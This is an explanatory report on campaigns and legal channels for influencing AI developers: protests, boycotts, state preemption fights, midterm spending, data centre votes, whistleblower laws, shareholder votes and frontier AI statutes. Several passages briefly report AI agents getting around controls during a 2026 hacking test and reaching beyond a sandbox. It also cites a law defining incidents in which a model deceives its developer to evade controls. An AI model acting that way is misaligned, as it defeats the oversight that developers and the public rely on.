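The improvement was also narrow. *Saving Face* (2020), a later audit of facial recognition, found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities on gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly tested them. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST examined 189 algorithms, mostly on other tasks. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, depending on the algorithm. IBM tried to correct its data by building a more varied collection of faces, but it used Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to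 this.

The audit had made the products fairer, but politics had more influence on what happened to them later. Shareholders and civil rights groups cited the audit when they asked Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to the police, and cities including San Francisco banned official use of the technology. After the protests over racism in June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon suspended police use, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress had passed a law. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire its gender-guessing feature.

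### Three public statements

Nobody has a comparable error rate for advanced AI risk, so critics have mostly relied on the standing of the people who agree with them. In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to step in if they refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

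No leading developer announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later. Altman said that April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he was describing the company's schedule and had not agreed to the letter's demand. The signatories had asked rival developers to stop together but had not offered them a way to check on each other.

The extinction-risk statement of May 2023 got further with governments, though it demanded only that the risk be made a global priority. Its brevity made it easy for the chief executives of three AI developers to sign, and their companies kept building advanced AI afterwards. That October, President Joe Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government, a rule that Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. In November, Britain held an international AI safety summit and set up a public institute to test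 frontier models. The British prime minister had met the three chief executives before the statement came out, so the statement probably added to a concern that ChatGPT's success had started.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks) until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, but the heads of the leading developers did not.

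Eleven months later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the bill would bar the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency existed. The Hugging Face breach, which happened between the statement and the bill, probably did more than the statement to persuade legislators. Still, the campaigners had already worked out a demand when the breach made people look for one.

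### Street protests and hunger strikes

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand that the company end its race towards general AI. Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis to promise publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading developers did the same. His request makes sense in an assurance game, where each company would hold back if it expected its rivals to. Neither company agreed. The London strikers stopped within three weeks and Reichstadter after about a month.

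The marches of 2026 were also small, with hundreds of people in London and about 120 at the two protests on the day of Anthropic's stock market listing. No developer is known to have changed its plans because of them. They got press coverage, but whether this helps depends on how the public sees the protesters.

The best evidence on the effects of outside pressure comes from other movements, particularly from research on the radical flank, the part of a movement with the most extreme aims or tactics. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments in which 2,772 people read about animal rights or climate groups. Participants supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a radical one, because the moderate group then seemed more reasonable. Radical tactics had this effect, but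 a radical agenda alone did not.

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory, in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. They surveyed more than 1,400 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil became slightly more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The survey had no comparison group that the protest could not have reached, so other news that month may have contributed to the increase.

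Violence is riskier. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow compared US counties near Black-led protests of the 1960s and found that white voters moved towards the Democrats after peaceful protests and towards the Republicans after violent ones. Stop AI is a radical flank of the AI movement, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In November 2025 OpenAI locked its San Francisco offices after a former member of the group allegedly threatened violence. Pause AI, which keeps to legal protest, might look more reasonable by contrast, but only to people who can tell the two groups apart. Climate campaigners are far better known, so the British result may not apply to AI groups.

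### The ChatGPT boycott

QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, began in early 2026 over a large donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump political committee. It grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract. By early March the organisers claimed that 1.5 million people had taken action. That total included pledges and shared posts as well as cancellations, and nobody outside the campaign checked it. Even if all of them had quit, they would have been about one in 600 of the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported at the time.

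Estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, show a sharper but briefer reaction. On 28 February, the day after the deal, Americans removed the ChatGPT app at almost four times the previous day's rate, and Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Removing an app does not cancel a subscription, and OpenAI has not published how many subscribers cancelled.

Altman announced changes to the contract within days, but his own staff were also objecting, so the boycott at most helped change one developer's conduct on one contract. It could not have slowed the race, because most boycotters switched to another frontier developer.

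### The fight over state AI laws

Critics of the industry have had more success defending laws than getting them passed. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so California, New York and Illinois wrote their own. Technology companies and the Trump administration have tried to override such laws with a single federal standard, which is known as preemption.

House Republicans first tried to block state AI laws by putting a ten-year moratorium on them into a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Republicans were circulating similar language again by November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. When that failed too, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states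 with "onerous" ones.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) sets out the industry's argument for federal preemption of state AI laws. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, and companies say they cannot follow so many different rules. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but almost all of that is extra tax revenue that depends on CCIA's assumption of faster AI adoption. Its president, Matt Schruers, made a better argument in December, when he told a panel that small firms might withdraw from states where compliance is too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

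Opponents reply that a president cannot cancel state laws by order. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this argument against each federal move, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But the administration had an effect without winning in court. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker version that relies mainly on notice. EPIC thinks the new law drops many important safety and testing requirements.

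In a similar case in Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

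In Congress the proposals have moved towards the states' position:

- **June 2026:** Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a House draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Later that month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze.
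- **July:** The two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only the largest models and would stop states adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.
- **September:** Senate negotiators were drafting a bill to let the government block unsafe models, which would also override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
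- **November:** Trahan proposed to turn the FRONTIER Act into a federal minimum, or "floor", so that stricter state laws would survive.

The November change came after the Democrats won the House, so the election may explain it better than the letter does. None of these bills had become law by early December. In September Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), the legislators behind the three state laws, wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* that progress in AI would probably outpace government action. They wanted third parties to be able to verify any pacing agreement between the laboratories.

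### Campaign money

Both sides of the preemption fight also spent money on the midterms, mostly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen helped to fund, wants light national regulation. Public First wants stricter rules and criticises part of the industry, but it is hardly an outsider because it has received money from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

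NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. These win rates are weak evidence of influence because a committee can raise its rate by backing candidates who are certain to win. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also backed many candidates in safe seats.

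The two networks spent the most on a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the state's frontier AI law, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost, but a single race cannot show that the spending against him was the cause. His defeat did not affect the state law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

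The result had consequences for the winning side, though. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and Leading the Future became warier. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published a few days before the election, found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become.

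### Votes on data centres

The 41 local votes on data centres on 3 November, of which the side that wanted limits won 40, covered several kinds of measure. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, lists them:

| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, for example on large sites only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
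| New rules on zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Defeated |
| Permission or terms for a particular site | 6 | Defeated |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Defeated |

Nine of the measures were only advisory. Most of the others gave residents a binding decision about what a company could build, which no public statement or march had obtained. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures. It also reports a claim from a group opposed to data centres that the campaigners' opponents outspent them by about 100 to 1.

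In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, residents filled public meetings until Smartland Energy withdrew its zoning request for a $900 million data centre. They then needed only 212 valid signatures to put a ban on large data centres on the ballot, and got 229. More than three-quarters of voters backed the ban. In Sunbury, also in Ohio, 78% of voters approved a ban that Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* credits with blocking a $2 billion Amazon project. That ban may not stop the project, however, because state law often protects projects that already have their permits.

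The industry argues that these votes were more about power bills and land than about AI. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Long's (2026) *Trump’s AI push collides with data center backlash*, says people can support American leadership in AI and still object to what a company builds near them. Lobbyists have an interest in saying so, but the measures support his claim. Many apply only to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts, a threshold based on demand on the grid regardless of what the computers do. *Data Centers on the Ballot*, the National Law Review's advice to developers, lists power demand, scale, land use and residents' wish for a say as the main concerns. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, likewise told Capital B that people nearly always brought up utility bills and data centres.

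Some objections to data centers concern power rather than local nuisance or fear of AI. Alex Roark, a former federal communications official, thinks voters were reacting to the concentration of power. He notes that many projects came with non-disclosure agreements and no public consultation (Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message*, 2026). People with that complaint might also support giving the public a say over AI itself, but that question was not on any ballot.

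A local ban on data centres can slow AI development even if nobody voted for it with that aim. The effect is probably small so far, because companies already want more power than they can get. In Texas alone, they have asked to connect about 200 gigawatts of new demand, more than twice the state's record peak. Local bans may even help the largest developers. National Law Review reports early signs that working data centres and fully approved sites are becoming more valuable as new ones get harder to build, which favours companies that already have them.

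### What the November elections changed

The clearest sign that supporting data centres can lose a politician an election came in June, when Stuart Adams, the Republican president of Utah's Senate, lost his primary by 43% to 34%. He had championed a proposed AI campus of up to nine gigawatts near the Great Salt Lake. Two county commissioners who backed the project also lost. A primary between Republicans is better evidence than a Democratic victory in November, because a national swing against the president's party can't explain the result.

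In November the Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, and took six governorships from the Republicans (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Dillen (2026), in *Voters Have Spoken*, credits opposition to data centres with giving the party its chance. But she heads Earthjustice Action, an environmental group that campaigns on the issue, and midterm elections usually go against the president's party. Her list of winners includes new or re-elected governors of six states, among them Ohio, Georgia and Michigan, who supported moratoriums on data centres.

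The new Congress will include people who have already written AI laws, such as Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. Several bills go well beyond the disclosure that states require. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and Trahan's rewrite would add audits of recursive self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place.

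Opponents can block these bills in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes, four more than the Democrats will have, and Trump can veto any that pass. The bill that had gone furthest by early December was a permitting bill on power lines that would protect households from the cost of supplying data centres with electricity. The outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to take it up.

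## The legal channels open to employees, shareholders and the public

Employees, shareholders and the public can already use several legal channels against an AI developer while bills on frontier AI are pending in Congress. Most of these channels are older than general-purpose AI. Each has its own rules on who may use it, what must have happened first and what a court or agency can order. Many of the protests since 2018 were not covered by any of them.

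### Strikes over working conditions and strikes over policy

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees in the United States, whether or not they have a union, when they engage in concerted activity over pay or working conditions. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union workers who had walked out of a freezing machine shop. An employee punished for concerted activity has six months to complain to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). The board can order the company to reinstate her and pay her lost wages, minus whatever she earned elsewhere in the meantime, but it cannot fine the company. A company that illegally dismissed an AI researcher would therefore owe her almost nothing if she found an equally well-paid job within a week.

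The Act does not cover independent contractors, managers or supervisors. It defines a supervisor as anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, discipline or direct other employees, so it probably excludes many of the senior researchers who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

Legal protection also depends on the subject of the protest. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed a union newsletter to discuss the minimum wage, a political question, because it affected employees' interests, but added that some causes are too remote from work to qualify. Strikes get less latitude. In 2008 the NLRB's general counsel advised that employers could apply their ordinary work rules to staff who walked out to influence Congress. The National Labor Relations Act would therefore probably protect engineers who struck for more staff on the night shift that monitors AI agents, because that concerns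 workload, but probably not employees who struck to make Google refuse classified Pentagon work.

The law is unsettled for cases between those two examples. In 2019 Google dismissed several employees who had campaigned against its work for US border agencies. The NLRB's lawyers declined to challenge some of the dismissals, then changed their minds in 2021 after a change of administration. The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on whether the campaign was about working conditions.

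Staff can also lose protection through the way they protest. In 1953 the Supreme Court let a television station dismiss technicians who handed out leaflets that attacked its programmes but did not mention their pay dispute. An engineer who publicly calls her company's model dangerous, without mentioning her job, is in much the same position. In 1939 the Court had also upheld the dismissal of workers who occupied a factory, an unhelpful precedent for the Google employees who held sit-ins over Project Nimbus.

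### A proposal for staff at rival companies to bargain in parallel

In November 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten proposed that safety-minded employees organise under these rules without seeking formal recognition as a union, which would take only two people and a name. The post suggested starting with issues that concern both safety and work, such as whistleblower protection or the size of safety teams. Its preferred issue was recursive self-improvement, because AI systems that do research would also take researchers' jobs.

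The post is right that two employees can engage in concerted activity without a union, provided that neither is a supervisor. Case law only partly supports its argument about recursive self-improvement. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer need not bargain with its union over closing part of the business, though it must bargain over the effects on staff. By analogy, researchers have a good claim to negotiate severance or retraining when AI takes over their work, but a weak claim to negotiate whether the company builds such a system.

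The post is broadly correct that employees who strike against their own employer purely over policy lose only their protection against dismissal. Pressure on other companies is riskier. In 1980 American dockworkers refused to unload Soviet goods in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that the refusal was an illegal boycott, even though its aim was political, and that the importer could sue the union for damages. In a strike over pay or conditions, a company can hire permanent replacements, but the strikers keep a right to return when suitable jobs open, contrary to the post's claim that the company can then fire them because their jobs are filled.

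The most ambitious part of the proposal deals with competition between developers. Suppose OpenAI tells its researchers to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because Anthropic will otherwise do so first. OpenAI's staff group would ask its counterpart at Anthropic whether it would strike if Anthropic built such a model. If so, both groups could refuse, and neither company would need to fear that the other would build it first. This conditional promise suits an assurance game. According to the post, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek could still go ahead.

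Companies that made this deal directly would risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. The post claims that unions face less scrutiny, and the case law partly supports this. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court exempted a union that acts in its own interest and does not combine with non-labor groups such as employers. But in *Allen Bradley v. Local 3* (1945), a New York electricians' union lost the exemption because it had joined manufacturers and contractors in shutting out their competitors. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Court held that a union loses the exemption if it agrees with one set of employers to impose terms on others.

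The exemption is therefore weakest where the proposal would be most useful to a company. The post recommends parallel deals partly because they give well-meaning executives an option when their own "hands are tied". If Sam Altman suggested the deal to his staff, or quietly welcomed it, a court could treat the two staff groups as go-betweens for the companies. A pact about how to design a model also has little to do with wages or hours, which the exemption exists to protect. The post concedes that its example may be on the border of legality, but argues that the risk is acceptable because any penalties would be weak. That is optimistic, since a plaintiff who wins an antitrust suit collects three times the loss.

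Confidentiality is a more immediate obstacle. To ask staff at a rival for a matching promise, organisers would have to describe an unreleased design, and labour law does not protect employees who reveal trade secrets. Petitioning the government is far safer. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), antitrust law has not applied to genuine joint lobbying, even by competitors. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to act, so it is well protected from antitrust claims.

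### Whistleblower laws

Concerted activity takes at least two people, but whistleblower laws can protect one person who passes information to somebody able to act on it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the United States has no general whistleblower law for the private sector. Only government employees have the protection that covers dangers as well as crimes.

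| Law | Who may use it | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US, 2002) | Staff of listed companies and of their contractors | Fraud on shareholders, breaches of stock market rules | Federal agencies, Congress, a supervisor |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger of a catastrophe, breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, a manager |
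| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security lapses, neglected dangers | Regulators, Congress, a supervisor |
| Employment Rights Act (UK, 1996) | Workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duty, dangers to health and safety | Employer and regulators; the press on stricter conditions |
| Whistleblower Directive (EU, 2019) | Workers, contractors, shareholders, job applicants | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Company or authorities; the public if they fail to act or the danger is imminent |

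According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the first law protects employees of listed companies with AI products only if they disclose fraud or a breach of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026.

The federal bill, the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), is broader. A person who suffered retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. She would only have to show that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest,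 and damages that include her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, so agreements like those OpenAI once used to silence departing employees could not block a protected disclosure.

The bill protects reports of some dangers that break no law, which LawAI, a research institute on AI law, considers its most important feature. However, it covers a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, not the danger by itself. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, who support the bill, warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) that any employer could claim that some response, however cosmetic, was appropriate. They want Congress to delete the phrase. The bill partly addresses this concern, because a whistleblower need only reasonably believe that the response was inadequate. But "appropriate" has no settled meaning in this area of law, and judges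 could take years to give it one.

Gitau and colleagues list other gaps:

- A researcher at an outside evaluator such as METR has no protection against the developer, because the developer doesn't employ her.
- The bill ignores breaches of state AI laws, which are ahead of federal law.
- It does not protect anyone who goes to the press or the public, even when official channels have failed.
- It does not clearly compensate people for shares they have not yet earned in full, which may be worth more than their salary.
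- An employer could still threaten the immigration status of an employee on a work visa.

The bill allows up to six years for a court action, but an employee must first complain to the Labor Department within 90 days, under the procedure of an aviation whistleblower law. An employee who relied on the six-year limit might lose the right to sue.

Six senators, three from each party, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. Its lead sponsor, the Republican Chuck Grassley, chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the bill went to the committee on health, education, labour and pensions. Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to that committee's chairman to support the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. On 14 July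 the Senate failed to open debate on the defence bill, with 50 votes for and 46 against, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

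The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, is in force but narrower. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update them monthly on the status of their reports, and inform directors every quarter. Employees can ask a court to stop retaliation while their case continues, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage others from reporting concerns.

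Legislators made several concessions to opponents of SB 53 in the bill's last weeks. They took contractors out of the whistleblower section, dropped independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written two weeks before the governor signed the bill. The title of Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) slightly overstates the problem, because SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower statute intact. A software engineer outside the safety team can still report a breach of the law, but SB 53 does not protect her if she reports a lawful danger, however large. It also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so it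 offers little to an employee worried about the Pentagon's lawful use of a model.

In Britain the main dispute has been about contracts. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act voids any term of a worker's agreement that tries to prevent a protected disclosure. Even so, some Google DeepMind staff in Britain have a clause that forbids them to criticise the company for life, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, who had both resigned over Google's military work, made the clause public on 21 October 2026. Nine days later, Google told staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave. It then removed the lifetime ban for new employees but left existing contracts unchanged.

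Section 43J makes the clause void only as far as it blocks a protected disclosure. A former employee who says that Google endangers people's health may have protection, but one who says that its military contracts are immoral probably has none. Even a void clause can keep people silent, because few will risk a lawsuit to find out whether it is enforceable.

EU law protects the widest group of people and gives whistleblowers the most freedom to go public. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and the European Commission runs an anonymous channel for reporting them. Member states provide the remedies, and an employer that punishes a whistleblower generally has to prove that it acted for another reason.

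### An engineer who sees a danger that breaks no law

Suppose an engineer at a large AI developer in San Francisco builds the environments used to test how well the company's models can hack. She notices that the agents could use an internal software tool to reach the internet. Her manager agrees but will not delay the test by a week. No statute forbids the test. She wants to warn a member of Congress and, if that fails, a journalist. Sayidali and colleagues consider a similar case, based on the Hugging Face breach, and conclude that it is unclear whether the current legal framework would protect the employee.

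Sarbanes-Oxley would help her only if her employer were subject to stock market rules and had misled investors, for example by claiming that its tests were sealed off. SB 53 probably does not cover her, because she builds test environments and does not assess risk. If a court took a broader view of her job, she would still need reasonable grounds to expect a catastrophe. Even an exact prediction of the July breach might not have qualified, because the breach injured nobody and there is no sign that the damage approached $1 billion.

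She has a better argument under SB 53, which obliges a large developer to follow its own published safety framework. If that framework promises sealed environments for hacking tests, running this test breaks the law after all, and California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports it to a government agency. Staff therefore have more protection when their company's published promises are specific, which may give companies a reason to keep them vague.

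She would have a fair case under the federal bill because the manager's refusal to wait looks like a failure to respond, though she would have to argue that a break-in at another company endangers public safety or national security. The bill would protect a report to Congress but not one to the journalist. New York law already protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but a computer intrusion may not count as one. The same problem arises under British law. In the EU she could argue that the company had neglected its duty under the AI Act to reduce systemic risks, and she could go public if the authorities did not act in time.

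Labour law would not automatically protect two engineers who complained together better than one who complained alone, because their complaint is about danger to outsiders. It would if they also objected to monitoring the test through the night without enough staff, which is a complaint about their own working conditions.

These laws would help an employee only after the company had punished her, and only if she could show that it did so because she spoke up. Astral Codex Ten warns that companies check how often each employee has opened a leaked document, and that someone who has already complained internally is easy to identify. SB 53's anonymous channel reduces the risk of being identified only if many people could have known about the problem.

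### Shareholder votes and founder control

Shareholders in a listed US company can put a proposal to its annual meeting under an SEC rule if they have held $2,000 worth of shares for three years or $25,000 worth for one year. Most proposals ask the board for a report, and the board may ignore the request even if a majority votes for it. For the 2025–26 season, SEC staff stopped reviewing most company requests to leave proposals off the ballot, so if a company excluded a proposal, the shareholder might have to go to court to challenge the decision.

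Several AI proposals came to a vote in 2024:

| Company | Report requested | Votes in favour | Founders' share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | Use of AI and ethical guidelines | About 43% | No founder control |
| Apple | Use of AI and ethical guidelines | About 38% | No founder control |
| Alphabet | Misinformation from generative AI | About 18% | About 51% |
| Meta | Misinformation from generative AI | About 17% | About 61% |

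The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg controls 61% of the votes at Meta, so a proposal he opposes fails even if every other shareholder supports it. If he voted against the 2024 proposal and all shares were voted, the 17% in favour was more than two-fifths of the other 39%, about the same share as at Netflix. The same calculation for Alphabet gives a little over a third. The low totals therefore reflect the founders' voting power more than the views of ordinary investors.

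None of these votes changed who decides at the company, and none was about loss of control of AI. They show only that a large minority of investors wanted more information, though such a minority can embarrass directors, especially where no founder protects them. Anyone who bought Anthropic shares on their first day of trading will not meet the one-year test until November 2027. Ordinary shareholders may have little influence there either, because before the listing the company set up a trust, whose members have no financial stake, with the power to choose most of the board.

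### The attorneys general and OpenAI

Public officials had much more power over OpenAI than its investors did, because OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit and its assets had to serve its charitable purpose of ensuring that general AI benefits humanity. In the United States, state attorneys general enforce such duties, and members of the public usually cannot sue to enforce them. OpenAI is registered in Delaware and based in California, so it answered to both states' attorneys general.

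In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. Former employees, AI researchers and a coalition of Californian charities wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware asking them to stop it. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both offices.

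The attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025, with conditions. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety committee can order the company to hold back a model. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of significant changes to its governance.

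Few outside campaigns have won anything as concrete, but the letters worked because two officials already had the legal power to block the deal, and OpenAI needed their consent to raise money on the terms it wanted. Campaigners don't have this legal route at Google or Meta, which were never charities. The conditions also depend on a committee being willing to use its power against the company it oversees.

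### State laws on frontier AI

SB 53 defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains models using more than a set amount of computing power. It must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Members of the public may also report incidents, but they can't sue, because only the attorney general can seek a fine. The reports are exempt from public records law, and the public will see only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027.

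It is doubtful that the July 2026 breach was a critical safety incident. Three of the four categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did get around controls, but lawyers could dispute whether they used deception and whether a hacking test counts as one designed to provoke it.

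From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a stricter deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated its removal from the final law.

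Illinois requires independent audits, a requirement that California dropped. California's audits would have checked each year, from 2030, whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A company can't end a legally required audit because it dislikes the findings, which is a clear advantage over the evaluator agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI. But an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own plan will pass a company that faithfully follows a weak one.

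These laws could be short-lived if Congress overrides them through the FRONTIER Act. Under the original bill, developers would submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Consultations and hearings

When a US agency makes a binding rule, it must usually publish a draft, accept comments from anyone and answer the significant ones. A court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored them. This is a little higher on Arnstein's ladder than ordinary consultation, since officials have to give reasons. Much AI policy is made without that duty. The White House received more than 10,000 comments on its AI action plan in early 2025 and did not have to answer any. In Europe, about 1,000 people and organisations contributed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts wrote. The contributors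 could see successive drafts and object to them, but they did not decide the final wording, and the code is voluntary.

In Congress, the public's main channel is the open hearing. Committees can compel witnesses to attend, and their testimony goes on the public record, though nobody outside Congress gets a vote. The record lets anyone compare what a witness has said at different times. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate panel that he favoured a federal agency to license powerful models. Two years later he told another that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

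No such comparison is possible for the nine AI Insight Forums that Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held in 2023. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) object that technology executives got extraordinary access to senators while the press and public could not attend, and that the Senate released no full record. Critics of the industry also attended the first forum, including union and civil rights leaders and Deborah Raji, who helped run the follow-up to the Gender Shades audit. But outsiders could not tell what the executives had claimed or whether anyone had corrected them. The resulting report emphasised new funding and contained little about guardrails.

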